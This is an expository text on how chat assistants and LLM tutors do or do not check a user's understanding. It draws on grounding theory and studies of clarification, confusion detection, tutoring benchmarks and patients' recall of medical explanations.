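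In chat, a reader can go back over a difficult step, and Clark and Brennan note that complicated instructions may be easier to read than to hear. But chat removes nearly all the evidence of understanding that takes little effort to give. The explainer cannot see a nod or a frown, and the user cannot murmur "uh huh" in the middle of a paragraph. Even when two people type to each other, an "okay" is hard to time and may interrupt.

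Clark and Brennan also listed eleven costs, or kinds of effort, in communication. The speaker has to plan and produce a message, the listener has to receive and understand it, and the two share the rest, such as waiting, changing speakers and repairing mistakes. When changing speakers takes a lot of effort, people try to do more in each turn. Between two people, the effort of typing limits how much they put in each turn. An LLM can produce 400 words in seconds, so nothing in the medium limits how much it sends at once, and almost all the effort of a long message falls on the user, who has to read it and then type any question about it.

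People who write to each other often notice when evidence of understanding is missing. Brennan's *The Grounding Problem in Conversations With and Through Computers* gives the example of Don and Michael, who are arranging by email to meet at a restaurant. If Michael does not reply, Don may telephone him, because sending the message has not settled the plan. Margaret's app, by contrast, was designed as if nothing more were needed after delivery.

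Listeners also seem to understand better when they can respond immediately. Fox Tree and Clark (2013), in *Communicative Effectiveness of Written versus Spoken Feedback*, cite an experiment by Schober and Clark in which people who identified objects from a partner's descriptions did better than overhearers, who heard the same words but could not ask about them.

### Repair and silence

When a failure of hearing or understanding needs repair, conversation analysts, who study recordings of everyday talk in close detail, ask who starts the repair and who completes it. Clark and Schaefer draw on the classic account by Schegloff, Jefferson and Sacks, and their examples show several patterns:

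- The speaker starts and completes the repair, as when someone abandons a sentence halfway and begins again.
- The listener starts it and the speaker completes it, as with "pardon" and the repeated question about Norman.
- The speaker starts it and the listener completes it. Someone unsure of a name refers to "a man called Annegra?" and the listener supplies "Allegra".
- The speaker discovers the trouble from the listener's answer. A man who asks who "evaluates" a property hears about the surveyor and has to explain that he meant who sets the price.

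Speakers prefer to correct themselves, and to do so before anyone prompts them. Clark and Brennan point out that this saves effort, since a correction that the listener prompts usually takes extra turns.

An explainer can rarely do this, because often only the listener can tell that something has gone wrong. In person a puzzled look may be enough to start the repair, but a chat user has to write a message. Some will decide it isn't worth the trouble, and others may be embarrassed. Lachenmaier, Sieker and Zarrieß (2025), in *Can LLMs Ground when they (Don't) Know*, review research showing that people in many cultures avoid contradicting each other openly, to protect the self-image that linguists call face. People do this even with robots, which have no self-image to protect. Listeners are probably reluctant to admit confusion too, because it puts their own face at risk. And some stay silent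 because, like the five-year-old, they believe they have understood.

An "ok" from the user does not settle whether they understood. In conversation, a listener who says "uh huh" is passing up a chance to start a repair, such as by asking for clarification. That usually implies understanding, but people also say "uh huh" when they are only half listening.

Users who do speak up about a problem may choose a method that works better with people than with chatbots. In *Seeking common ground with a conversational chatbot* (Dombi, Sydorenko and Timpe-Laughlin, 2025), 32 Hungarian speakers chatted in English with an LLM-based bot on three consecutive days. They at first approached it as if it were human, then changed how they opened conversations, how directly they spoke and how they repaired communication problems. Dombi and colleagues also describe an earlier study of a bot for booking medical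 appointments. When users of that bot hit a problem, they mostly rephrased what they had said, which seemed to be the least effective of their strategies.

The explainer, too, can leave a misunderstanding uncorrected. Lachenmaier and colleagues asked three LLMs questions that assumed something false. For example, they asked whether voters resented a German party for opposing border controls, when the party in fact supported them. Llama 3, an open model from Meta, replied that many voters were angry about this opposition. It then looks as if both sides accept the false belief. A careful partner would have started a repair, even if it hurt the user's pride a little.

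### One explanation, delivered twice

Suppose a woman asks a chat assistant why her mortgage debt has fallen by only $14,000 in five years when she has paid $72,000. She borrowed $200,000 at 6% a year over 30 years, so her monthly payment is $1,199. Her question is about mortgages, not the assistant's own behaviour.

A 400-word reply might cover five points: how the bank works out each month's interest, how her payment divides between interest and debt, why that division changes over time, what an extra payment would do, and what to check before making one. As the assistant finishes each point, it has no evidence that she understood it or is even still reading. Then she types "Thanks, that helps", which acknowledges the whole message. She may have understood all five points, or she may have been relieved by one and skipped the rest. At the rate in the British recordings, a spoken explanation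 of this length would have drawn more than forty acknowledgements. Each would have been weak evidence, but a missing or hesitant one would have shown the speaker roughly where the trouble was.

In the second version, the assistant covers the same ground in five short messages.

| The assistant explains that... | She responds by... | It now has evidence that... |
|---|---|---|
| the bank charges 0.5% a month on what she still owes, and whatever is left of her payment reduces the debt. | typing "ok". | she has seen the message and decided not to ask about it. |
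| $1,000 of her first payment was interest and only $199 reduced the debt. | asking whether the bank takes all its interest before she starts paying off the house. | she followed the figures but drew the wrong rule from them. |
| the bank works out the interest afresh each month, so a smaller debt means less interest. It asks how an extra $5,000 now would affect next month's interest. | answering that it would be $25 lower. | she can apply the right rule to a new case. |
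| the $25 would go towards the debt instead, and the loan would end about 18 months early if she kept up the same payments. | asking whether there is a fee for paying extra. | she sees the benefit and is considering it. |
| some lenders charge a fee, so she should check first, and she should keep some savings for emergencies. | saying that she will ring the bank tomorrow. | she knows her next step, though nothing shows whether she took in the advice about savings. |

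Her second response reveals a misunderstanding that the long message could have left in place. The long message might well have contained the correct rule, but she would have replied "Thanks" whether or not she had read it properly.

The example is invented, and she is a helpful conversation partner. If she had typed "ok" five times, the short messages would have produced little more evidence of understanding than the long one. Breaking up the text gives her more chances to respond, but the question about the extra $5,000 tests her understanding better, because she can answer it only by using the rule.

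### What language models do

Early chat models rarely sought this kind of evidence. *Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations* (Shaikh, Gligorić and colleagues, 2023) compared GPT-3.5 with people who were giving emotional support, teaching English or asking for donations to charity, using 100 conversations of each kind. For each message from the supporter, teacher or persuader, GPT-3.5 wrote a replacement based on the conversation up to that point. GPT-4 then identified the messages that asked for clarification, asked a follow-up question or simply acknowledged what the other person had said. GPT-3.5's messages were 77.5% less likely than the human ones to do any of these. In the emotional support conversations, 28% of the human supporters' messages asked a follow-up question, compared with 11% of GPT-3.5's, and GPT-3.5 never asked for clarification.

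Training was part of the cause. Developers usually finish training a chat model by rewarding it for replies that people or other models have preferred. During this stage, a small open model agreed less and less with human supporters about when to ask a question or acknowledge what someone had said. In the data the researchers used, 13.8% of the preferred replies contained a question, compared with 18.4% of the rejected ones. When instructed to ask more questions, GPT-3.5 asked follow-up questions in 42% of its messages, far more than the humans did, and still timed them less well than a second human would have.

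These were simulated replies, so Shaikh next turned to records of real use. In *Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding*, Shaikh, Mozannar and colleagues (2025) analysed two sets of logs of people chatting with OpenAI models, and a third in which a human played the assistant. The LLMs asked for clarification in 2% of their turns, while users asked the LLMs to clarify in 6% of theirs. Users asked about 16 times as many follow-up questions as the LLMs did. The LLMs gave more than the user had reasonably asked for in 45% of their turns, compared with 5% for the humans playing the assistant. This comparison is rough because the conversations with human assistants involved different tasks.

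Users who had corrected or restated a request were also more likely to do so again. In one set of logs, 12% of users' first messages corrected or restated an earlier request, but after one such message, the next did the same 30% of the time. Some requests are harder than others, so the early failure need not have caused the later one.

The researchers then built a benchmark, Rifts, from 1,740 opening messages in these logs. They trained a model to predict from a user's message alone whether the user would go on to ask for more, correct the assistant, seek clarification or do none of these. They kept messages for which the prediction was confident and matched what the user had done. An assistant scores a point for asking a follow-up question when the user went on to ask for more, asking for clarification when the user went on to correct the assistant or seek clarification, and just answering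 otherwise. For example, "I need to remove a heart" calls for clarification, while a request to convert one data type to another in the programming language Rust does not.

The seven models tested, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, averaged 23%, which is worse than the 33% expected from guessing. They nearly always answered without asking a question, so they were right on 96% of the messages that needed no question and 2% of the others. When the researchers used their prediction model to decide when to tell a small Llama model to ask, its score rose to 54%. That gain is somewhat inflated, since the same method had chosen the test messages. The scoring is also strict, because a useful reply to "What causes tailbone pain?" could list the common causes and then ask about a recent fall. *ClarifyMT-Bench* (2025) found a similar habit in ten LLMs, which tended to answer too early when a request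 was ambiguous and did worse as the conversation went on.

Models acting as tutors have a different problem. *TeachLM* (Perczel, Chow and Demszky, 2025) compared human tutors with models from five developers, including GPT-5. The human figures come from about 80,000 hours of online tutoring arranged by Polygence, where two of the three authors work. The models tutored a simulated student, an LLM trained on what real students said in those sessions.

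| | Human tutors | Most models |
|---|---|---|
| Words per tutor turn | 72 | 150–300 |
| Student's share of the words | About 30% | 5–15% |
| Questions per turn, where there were any | 1.5 | 3–4 |
| Turns before the tutor wrapped up | 150–160 | 30–80 |

Some of this gap arises because the human tutors and students were speaking, and people use more words when they speak than when they type. When real students typed to an earlier GPT-4 tutor that Polygence had built, they contributed only 10.5% of the words. These models asked more questions than human tutors, but they asked several at a time, and when a student answers one of four, the tutor has to guess about the other three. Counting questions can therefore make a poor explainer look attentive. Training models on the tutoring transcripts roughly doubled the student's share of the conversation and produced about 50% more turns, so this behavior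 can change.

Studies from 2026 still find a difference between models and people. In *A Benchmark to Assess Common Ground in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026), people working with GPT-4.1 began by trying to clarify things, but the model did not. In *LVLMs and Humans Ground Differently in Referential Communication*, Zeng, Li and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5.2 on a classic task in which a director describes 12 similar-looking baskets so that a matcher can put pictures of them in the right order. The matcher has four extra baskets to rule out, and the pair repeats the task four times with the baskets in a new order.

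Human pairs gained about 4 percentage points in accuracy with each round while using about 75 fewer words, because they settled on short names for the baskets. When GPT-5.2 directed a human matcher, its descriptions also became shorter, but accuracy fell by about 15 points per round, and its wording overlapped less with the previous round's. A short name works only if both partners have accepted it and keep using it. When a human directed GPT-5.2, accuracy did not change significantly. The researchers had turned off the model's step-by-step reasoning to keep its replies quick, so the experiment may understate the model's ability.

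### When a check is worth its cost

People who use a chat assistant as a tool usually want an answer, and a program that keeps asking whether they follow would annoy them. Grounding theory partly supports this preference, since it predicts that people will avoid effort their purpose does not require. *Grounding Gaps* acknowledges that constant checking is irritating and that assuming understanding may be fine in casual chat. Someone converting a data type in Rust can run the code to see whether it works.

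The sensible response is to match the effort to the stakes and the uncertainty. Zeng and colleagues contrast air traffic control, which may demand perfect accuracy, with small talk in a checkout line. *Navigating Rifts* suggests using decision theory to choose when a system should ask, and a simple version would be to ask when

*p* × *q* × *L* > *c*,

where *p* is the chance of a misunderstanding, *q* the chance that the question would reveal it, *L* the cost if nobody notices and *c* the cost of asking. Suppose a misreading of the Rust request has a 2% chance, would waste two minutes, and a question would catch it nine times out of ten. The question would save about two seconds on average, which is less than the time it takes to read. With Margaret, the chance of a misunderstanding was high and the possible cost was untreated high blood pressure, so even a tiresome question would have been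 worth it.

The formula also explains why "Does that make sense?" is a poor check. It takes little effort, but a user who is lost, embarrassed or wrongly confident can say yes, so *q* is close to zero. Asking Margaret what she planned to tell her doctor would take slightly more effort and reveal much more. Users also give some evidence of understanding without any extra effort. The mortgage holder asked about a fee for her own purposes, and her question showed that she had followed the previous step.

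Asking people questions can also make them less likely to catch mistakes in the reply. In *Is That Clear?*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) gave 180 people three everyday decisions each, such as choosing a smart lock that someone could install within a week. For half of them, the assistant first asked two questions about their preferences. In both groups, two of the three replies broke one of the stated requirements. People who had answered questions felt better understood and were more satisfied, but they spent less time checking the replies and more often accepted them unchanged, including the faulty ones. They were more likely to accept a fault when one of the questions had covered that part of the decision.

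Answering the assistant's questions seems to have given people evidence that it had understood them, and they relied too much on that evidence. The questions may not be the only cause, because the replies that followed them also fitted people's preferences better. A system that asks about preferences should list the user's requirements beside its answer and show how the answer meets each one, so that the user can easily spot a problem such as a three-week wait to have a lock installed.

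## Detecting confusion and responding to it

Kimi's algebra tutor has more evidence of confusion than Margaret's app, because Kimi keeps getting the answer wrong. She is a second-year undergraduate preparing for an exam. After each of her three mistakes, the system tells her to subtract 3 from both sides and then divide by 2, which gives *x* = 4. Mathur and Desai don't print the equation, but these steps fit 2*x* + 3 = 11. Kimi can do the arithmetic but misreads which term to isolate first. She might divide by 2 before subtracting and forget to divide the 3, which would give her *x* + 3 = 5.5 and an answer of 2.5. The system doesn't explain why she should subtract first.

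Mathur and Desai argue that a human tutor would notice the pattern and change course. The tutor might ask Kimi what she thinks went wrong, try an analogy, or go back to an earlier idea that she needs for this one. Like Margaret's story, this scenario is a composite. Its tutor is skilled enough to work out what Kimi has misunderstood, but research on real tutors suggests that many cannot do this.

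### Confusion, error, ignorance and disagreement

In *Confusion*, a review of research on emotion and learning, D'Mello and Graesser (2014) argue that people become confused when they meet information that contradicts what they know, or that they cannot fit into it, and realize that something is wrong. They tentatively classify confusion as an emotion because it has a characteristic feeling and facial expression. On this account, a person can be wrong or lack information without being confused.

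The distinction matters because each state calls for a different reply. The table shows how each might appear in Kimi's messages.

| State | What is happening | What Kimi might type | A helpful reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error | She has a wrong answer and may be sure of it. | "*x* = 2.5" | Ask her to put 2.5 back into the equation, where it gives 8 instead of 11. |
| Ignorance | She lacks a piece of information. | "What does 'isolate' mean?" | Tell her. |
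| Disagreement | She understands the explanation and rejects it. | "You can divide first if you divide the 3 as well." | Agree, because she is right. |
| Confusion | She sees that something doesn't fit and can't tell why. | "I did what you said and still got 2.5." | Find the step where her working goes wrong. |

One state often turns into another. Kimi starts with an error and becomes confused once she puts 2.5 into the equation and sees that it fails. Mathur and Desai describe her as having a conceptual confusion, but by the narrower definition she may have a misconception at first and feel confused only after the system has marked her wrong again. A system that waited for signs of confusion would not detect the problem in her first two attempts.

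### What confusion looks like in text

Users rarely announce that they are confused. D'Mello and Graesser recorded 28 people in 32-minute sessions with AutoTutor, a program that teaches through typed conversation. The learners, their peers and trained judges later watched the recordings and labelled the learners' emotions at about 100 points per session. They identified many emotional episodes, but the learners' 1,167 typed responses contained only one explicit statement of emotion, "I'm confused". Transcripts of 50 sessions with human tutors contained almost as few such statements. But observers who coded 50 hours of expert human tutoring recorded confusion more often than any other emotion.

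Asking people whether they understand is not a reliable way to detect confusion. Researchers who analysed one-to-one tutoring found that students' answers to questions such as "Do you understand?" were a very misleading guide to what they understood.

A chat system therefore has to rely mostly on implicit signs. In person these include a lowered brow, tightened eyelids and a more upright posture. These don't appear in a text chat, but other signs do. When confused, AutoTutor's learners gave shorter and slower responses, used fewer connecting words such as "because", and sometimes typed "Please repeat" instead of an answer. Confusion was also more common early in a session, after vague hints and after negative feedback.

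Most of these signs have explanations other than confusion. A short answer may come from someone in a hurry, and a repeated question may mean that the first reply missed the point. But repetition makes some explanations much less likely. Suppose Kimi's tutor starts out thinking that she is four times as likely to be careless as to have a misconception. A careless student makes this particular mistake on one problem in five, and a student with the misconception makes it nine times in ten. Each mistake multiplies the odds of a misconception by 4.5. After one mistake, the two explanations are about equally likely. After two, a misconception is about five times as likely, and after three, about 23 times. The numbers are invented, but with similar ones the tutor should still change its approach after the second mistake.

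In *Micro-Level AI Feedback Features and Student Responses in Consecutive LLM Tutoring Interactions*, Sharmin, Abrar and colleagues (2026) studied 16,851 exchanges between students on an undergraduate AI course and a tutor running on GPT-4o mini. An open model labelled a student's message as confused if it repeated or rephrased the previous question or made the same error again. On a sample of 150 pairs of exchanges, the model's labels agreed closely with those of two human coders (kappa of 0.92 to 0.95, where kappa measures agreement beyond chance and 1 is perfect).

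Software can thus find such messages reliably once someone has defined them, but good agreement on a label does not prove that the students felt confused. The definition also misses the first time a student is lost, since nothing has been repeated yet. The model labelled 1,912 messages as confused, about 11% of the total, and 194 of these were the last message in their conversation. Those students may have understood the tutor's final reply, given up or asked a friend, and their silence does not show which.

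### How well human tutors diagnose

A good human tutor may not be the right standard for judging software, because tutors can misjudge what their students understand. *Can Tutors Diagnose Students' Understanding?* (Jeong, Siler and Chi, 1997) raised this doubt. Chi, Siler and Jeong (2004) then reanalysed recorded tutoring sessions to compare what tutors thought their students understood with what the students actually understood. The tutors could judge how much of the correct account a student had grasped, but they were "dismal" at working out what a student believed instead. They overestimated students' correct understanding and underestimated their incorrect understanding. Nückles and Renkl, who used the same method with 22 tutors and their students, describe this difficulty as well established.

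Helping Kimi takes the skill that these tutors lacked. It is easy to see that she does not yet know how to solve the equation, but much harder to notice that she has a rule of her own and work out what it is.

Teaching experience helps somewhat. In a comparison of 21 teachers and 25 university students who tutored people about blood circulation, the teachers judged more accurately whether a learner knew a little or a lot, and how many of the relevant concepts the learner would know. But experienced teachers may not be trying to diagnose misconceptions. Putnam (1987) watched six of them teach addition to five simulated students and one real one. The teachers worked through what he called a curriculum script, a loosely ordered set of skills, activities and strategies for teaching the topic, and adjusted it as they went. He had expected each teacher to build a detailed picture of the student's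 misconceptions and then correct them.

Students nevertheless learn more from one-to-one tutoring than from other teaching, so precise diagnosis may not matter much. A script may be enough for a student with common difficulties, because it already contains a second activity to try when the first one fails. Kimi's system had no second activity. Much of the benefit of tutoring may also come from the student's own effort. D'Mello and Graesser cite a study of physics tutoring in which students rarely learned a concept unless they had first got stuck, whatever explanation the tutor gave.

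Software might be better than people at diagnosing confusion in some subjects. If Kimi types 2.5, a program can test common wrong rules and find that dividing 11 by 2 and then subtracting 3 gives that number, which a random slip would rarely produce. This works for algebra because the program can infer the rule from the wrong answer, but it can't do that when Margaret says nothing.

### When confusion helps

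A tutor that immediately removed all confusion might teach less. D'Mello and Graesser report that when observers coded the emotions of 34 AutoTutor users every five minutes, confusion was the only emotion that predicted how much the users learned. This is a correlation, but D'Mello, Lehman and colleagues later induced confusion deliberately in experiments published in 2014.

Participants learned to evaluate scientific studies by discussing flawed examples with two animated characters, a tutor and a fellow student. In some discussions the characters contradicted each other, and the participant had to decide who was right. The characters corrected any false information before the discussion ended. Participants were reluctant to admit that the contradictions confused them, but their answers to follow-up questions revealed it. Participants who were confused by a contradiction learned substantially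 more than they did in discussions without one, and could better spot flaws in studies quite unlike those they had discussed. When a contradiction did not confuse them, they learned about as much as they did without one. A later study produced a similar result by telling participants that some of their correct answers were wrong.

The researchers could randomly assign contradictions but not confusion. The people who became confused may have been those attentive enough to notice that the characters disagreed, and attentive people learn more anyway. The experiments are therefore better evidence that contradictions can help attentive learners than that feeling confused is useful in itself. D'Mello and Graesser take a related view, attributing the learning to the thinking people do to resolve their confusion.

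If that is right, unresolved confusion should do little good. In another experiment, people studied how devices such as doorbells and toasters work and then had to diagnose a fault. Those whose confusion rose and then fell did better on a later test than those whose confusion kept climbing. *Interventions to Regulate Confusion during Learning* (Lehman, 2014) similarly concludes that learners benefit from confusion only if they work to resolve it, and that they cannot always do so. D'Mello and Graesser suggest that unresolved confusion leads to frustration and eventually to boredom. They call the useful range between too little and too much the "zone of optimal confusion", but have not established its limits. They also advise against deliberately confusing learners who are struggling, poorly motivated or likely to drop out.

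How long to leave someone confused depends on what they want from the conversation. Kimi wants to be able to solve equations in an exam without help. After her first wrong answer, asking her to check 2.5 in the equation would be better than giving her the method, because she would discover the conflict for herself. By the third wrong answer, she needs more help. Margaret was not trying to learn about blood pressure, so leaving her to puzzle over her readings would have gained nothing.

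### Whether models adjust to a confused student

Liu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Discerning Minds or Generic Tutors?*, tested whether LLMs change their teaching when a student's state changes. Their benchmark, GuideEval, starts from 800 real conversations between middle-school students and an AI tutor. Annotators corrected factual errors in the tutor's messages and labelled each student message as showing a right answer, a wrong answer, understanding or confusion. Liu and colleagues then created a counterpart for many of the student messages, replacing a right answer with a wrong one or an expression of understanding with one of confusion, and kept the earlier conversation the same. This paired-state test lets the researchers check whether the tutor's reply changes as it should when only the student's expressed state changes.

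The finished benchmark has 5,177 items. GPT-4o-mini scored the replies and, in a comparison, agreed with human scores at least 89% of the time on every measure. A reply to a right or wrong answer earned 1 point for stating clearly whether the answer was correct, 0.5 for only implying it and 0 for misjudging it. A reply to a student who was wrong or confused earned a further point for reworking the explanation, for example with an analogy or smaller steps. The table shows average scores for six of the fifteen models.

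| Model | Affirmed a right answer | Corrected a wrong answer | Reworked the explanation after a wrong answer | Reworked the explanation after "I'm confused" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.95 | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.85 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.93 | 0.41 | 0.55 | 0.88 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.87 | 0.43 | 0.61 | 0.62 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.85 | 0.55 | 0.70 | 0.93 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.81 | 0.60 | 0.77 | 0.87 |
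| SocraticLM | 0.91 | 0.14 | 0.07 | 0.49 |

Models were much better at confirming right answers than at correcting wrong ones. Most adapted more readily when a student said they were confused than when a wrong answer was the only sign of trouble. GPT-4.1 was the exception among the general-purpose models, reworking its explanation for confused students only 62% of the time, compared with 78% to 96% for the others. SocraticLM, which was trained to teach by asking questions, did worse than the general model it was built from on every measure in the table except confirming right answers.

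Many models earned 0.5 for correcting errors by making a vague comment or changing the subject, so Claude Sonnet 4's score of 0.48 does not mean that it endorsed half of the wrong answers. Some of these replies may be better teaching than the score implies. When a student said that five pieces of chocolate shared among four children would give each child "one fourth", Qwen3-32B called the answer interesting and asked how to share one piece among four. Liu and colleagues count this as a failure because the student never learns that the answer was wrong. But the question is a smaller step towards the right answer, and some teachers would prefer the student to find the mistake alone.

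Other failures are harder to defend. After DeepSeek-V3 explained that 1 and −1 are their own reciprocals, a student wrote "I'm a bit confused." The model told the student to think carefully about what a reciprocal is, then asked for the reciprocal of *a*, without explaining anything new. GPT-4.1 congratulated a student for finding that a divisor was 30 when it was 36. Models also responded to confusion that wasn't there. Gemini 2.5 Pro told a student who had correctly answered 2.4 that they might be a bit confused. This kind of response can cause confusion by giving a student reason to doubt a correct answer.

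Liu and colleagues improved a small model, Qwen3-8B, by training it on replies from a stronger model that had instructions for handling each student state. They selected the training examples with the benchmark's own scoring method, so the gains partly show that the model learned what the benchmark rewards. More fundamentally, GuideEval scores the tutor's reply without a student responding to it, so a reply that reworks the explanation earns its point even if the new version is just as confusing.

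### What students did next

Sharmin and colleagues examined 1,718 confused messages that had a later message in the same conversation. They tested which features of the tutor's reply were associated with signs of understanding or further confusion in the student's next message. Students were confused again 25.8% of the time and showed understanding 11.7% of the time. In the other cases, over 60%, they continued with the same topic and gave no clear sign of either.

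The tutor's replies to confused students averaged 442 words, about six times the length of a human tutor's spoken turn in the *TeachLM* recordings. Only 5.2% of the replies contained an analogy, comparison or example that the labelling model counted as a concrete explanation. The table gives odds ratios, each adjusted for the other two features and for some students contributing many messages. An odds ratio of 1 means no association.

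| Feature of the reply | Odds of understanding next | Odds of confusion next |
|---|---|---|
| Each extra 100 words | 0.80 | 1.10 |
| A concrete example, analogy or comparison | 2.08 | 0.52 |
| Encouragement or acknowledgement of difficulty | 1.03 | 1.16 |

Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it does not. At the average rate of understanding, 11.7%, an odds ratio of 0.80 means that 100 more words went with a fall to about 9.6%. Among the shortest quarter of replies, 16.2% of students showed understanding next, compared with 6.1% among the longest quarter. The rate was 21.1% for replies with a concrete example and 11.2% for those without. That difference is large, but only 90 replies had an example, and 19 of them were followed by understanding. The association between examples and further confusion narrowly missed statistical significance. Encouraging language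 had no detectable association with either outcome, but only 198 replies contained any, so a modest effect in either direction is possible.

None of this shows that shorter replies cause understanding, because the difficulty of the question could produce the whole pattern. Suppose 100 students have easy problems and 100 have hard ones, and 20% of the first group and 5% of the second will understand next, whatever the tutor writes. The tutor usually writes more about hard problems, so 80 of the easy ones and 20 of the hard ones get short replies, and the rest get long ones. Short replies would then be followed by understanding 17% of the time and long ones 8% of the time, even though length had no effect. This gap is close to the one that Sharmin and colleagues found. Similarly, questions that lend themselves to examples may be easier to clear up.

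A second difficulty is how understanding was measured. Sharmin and colleagues counted students as having understood if they said so or moved to a new topic without further signs of confusion. This follows the idea from grounding theory that people carry on when they have understood well enough, but a student who gave up after a short reply and moved on would also be counted as having understood. A long reply raises more points to ask about, which could keep a student on the same topic even if they understood most of it.

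The study is still useful because it shows how seldom the tutor did anything concrete when a student was stuck. To find out whether that matters, researchers would need to randomly assign students replies of different lengths, with and without examples, and then test what the students understood.

### Newer tutors and students who think differently

Two benchmarks from October 2026 tested newer models on tutoring that has to work from the individual student's thinking. *MUSE* (Cen and Sonkar, 2026) used 150 programming problems, each with a simple but slow solution, a better one and the best one. One problem is to find the two numbers in a list that add up to a target. A simulated student might propose checking every pair, which works but is slow for a long list. A tutor can help the student finish that solution, or steer them towards a faster one that records the numbers already checked.

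The researchers made sure that the student's approach differed from any the tutor had suggested. They measured how often the tutor supported the student's approach or gave advice that would suit any approach. The tutor opened with its own guidance in half of the conversations and first asked what the student was thinking in the other half. The student gave either sound or flawed reasons for the approach.

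| Tutor | Sound reasons: guidance first | Sound reasons: question first | Flawed reasons: guidance first | Flawed reasons: question first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 120B | 34% | 53% | 35% | 42% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 47% | 59% | 51% | 54% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 47% | 46% | 41% | 28% |
| Gemma 4 12B | 38% | 51% | 42% | 42% |

Tutors redirected students in roughly half of the conversations or more. Asking first helped three of the four tutors by 12 to 20 percentage points when the student's reasons were sound. It helped much less when the reasons were flawed, and Llama did worse. With 150 conversations in each cell, differences of a few points could be due to chance. The results suggest that a diagnostic question is useful only if the tutor can use the answer, and that an answer combining a workable plan with a bad reason is harder to use than a sound one.

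The students here were not confused. Steering someone towards a faster method is not always bad teaching, but a tutor may treat a difference in method as a mistake. If Kimi had said that she wanted to divide first, a tutor could have told her that this works as long as she divides every term, and she would have reached *x* + 1.5 = 5.5. A tutor that insisted on subtraction would have hidden the one error in her method. Training can reduce the problem. After Cen and Sonkar trained Gemma on examples of responsive tutoring, it supported students with flawed reasons 60% of the time, up from 42%. The students were scripted, and one of the tutors, GPT-OSS, also wrote their reasoning and judged all the replies, so it is unclear how far the gains carry over to real students.

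*TutorCaseBench* (2026) draws on 300 published case studies of students with learning and behavioural difficulties. An LLM extracted what the students did and which of their teachers' responses worked, then wrote 923 short dialogues that each end at a difficult moment. Eleven models wrote either the tutor's next reply or a plan for the following weeks. A response succeeded if it applied at least one approach that had worked in the case study. The best model, Claude Opus 4.7, succeeded 55.8% of the time, followed by GPT-5.5 at 54.7%.

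The researchers conclude that models recognise a good response more easily than they produce one. This holds for the longer plans, where Claude Opus 4.7 chose the right approach from four options 63.0% of the time but wrote a successful plan only 43.3% of the time. It does not hold for the next reply, where the same model wrote a successful one 67.0% of the time and chose correctly 63.2% of the time. Seven of the eleven models did better at writing the next reply than at choosing it. The two tasks are scored differently, so small gaps between them mean little.

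Weaker models tended to give everyone the same reply. Half of Llama 4 Maverick's next replies contained "take a deep breath". When the researchers gave the models approaches from similar cases, ten of the eleven wrote better next replies, with an average gain of about 10 points. A designer could therefore supply much of what the models lacked.

One failure resembles Kimi's. A student who had difficulty with language read "5 times more" as an instruction to add, and wrote 10. His teacher had succeeded by using simpler words such as "double" and "triple". All eleven models instead corrected the answer, explained multiplication or asked him why he had added. The benchmark counts all these responses as failures, which seems harsh on the models that asked. They saw only the task and a short dialogue, while the scoring drew on the full case study. A tutor who does not yet know that language is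 the difficulty has good reason to ask.

In another case, a student refused to present her work because she believed it was wrong. The models responded that mistakes are acceptable, but her work was correct and she needed someone to check it with her. Her distress came from a misunderstanding that comfort alone did not correct.

### Choosing the next reply

Repeating an explanation makes sense when someone has missed a word, as when a caller does not catch a street number. A chat user can reread the first version, so a second copy adds almost nothing. If an explanation has failed twice, the cause is probably something it leaves out.

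Adding length is a poor alternative. The evidence against it is only correlational, but Sharmin and colleagues found nothing in its favour.

Three other responses have better support, though none of it is conclusive. The most direct evidence is for a new representation, such as an example or an analogy, and comes from the students who showed understanding about twice as often after one. Kimi's tutor could drop the symbols and say, "I'm thinking of a number. I double it, add 3 and get 11. What did I have before I added the 3?" Kimi has to undo the addition first because it happened last, a reason the original explanation left out.

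The case for a smaller step rests more on teaching theory than on measured results. In *MathDial*, a collection of tutoring dialogues that Sharmin and colleagues describe, teachers cleared up confusion in about 89% of conversations, mostly by asking questions that led the student forward in small steps. However, the students were simulated, and simulated students tend to be more cooperative than real ones. For Kimi, a smaller step would be to cover the 2*x* with a finger and ask what number plus 3 makes 11.

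A diagnostic question is the best choice when the tutor does not know what has gone wrong. Research on human tutors suggests that this is most of the time. Asking "What did you do first, and why?" after Kimi's second mistake would probably have revealed her rule. The question takes little effort to answer, and the tutor could tell from her answer whether she needs the number puzzle, the covered term or just a reminder to divide the 3 as well.

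Whichever reply the tutor chooses, it can check whether the reply worked by giving Kimi a new problem. Given 5*x* + 4 = 19, she will answer 3 if she now has the right method, and −0.2 if she still divides 19 by 5 without also dividing the 4.

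## The user's emotional state

Kimi's confusion came from the algebra. Users also bring emotions, such as fear of a diagnosis, that have little to do with how well an explanation is written but may affect how they receive even a clear one. People often treat three claims as one: that emotion changes how much a person takes in, that it changes what they need explained, and that acknowledging it makes them trust the explainer and want to continue. Any of these could be true without the others. A frightened patient might remember everything and still need a different explanation from a calm one, and a kind word might win trust without helping anyone understand.

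### Emotion and memory

Most of the evidence on how much people take in comes from medicine, where doctors explain complicated things to people who have just heard bad news. According to HealthDay's *Don't Forget What the Doctor Tells You* (2003), Roy Kessels of Utrecht University concluded that patients forget up to 80% of what a doctor tells them as soon as they leave, and that nearly half of what they do remember is wrong. Later researchers usually quote a range of 40% to 80%, but individual studies vary. *What factors affect patients' recall of general practitioners' advice?* did not confirm that range among its patients, who each had a single health problem, but found that a doctor who gave four instructions could be almost certain that the patient would forget one or two. Patients in *Does information structuring improve recall of discharge information?* remembered about 10 statements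 on average, or 27.8% of what their doctors had said.

Much of this forgetting can be explained without emotion. *Patient-Reported Use of Personalized Video Recordings to Improve Neurosurgical Patient-Provider Communication* cites research in which 81.8% of patients who heard two statements remembered both, but only 3.0% of those who heard seven or more remembered them all. If patients remembered each statement independently, the first figure would imply a 90% chance of remembering each one, and about half of those who heard seven would remember them all. Either each extra statement made the others harder to remember, or the patients who heard the most also had the most to cope with.

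Stress could make listening harder if coping with it uses up a patient's attention. HealthDay also reported a study in which Jansen and colleagues recorded 260 adults' first consultations with a cancer specialist. Patients with a worse prognosis remembered less, but they may also have been sicker or had more complicated treatment to hear about.

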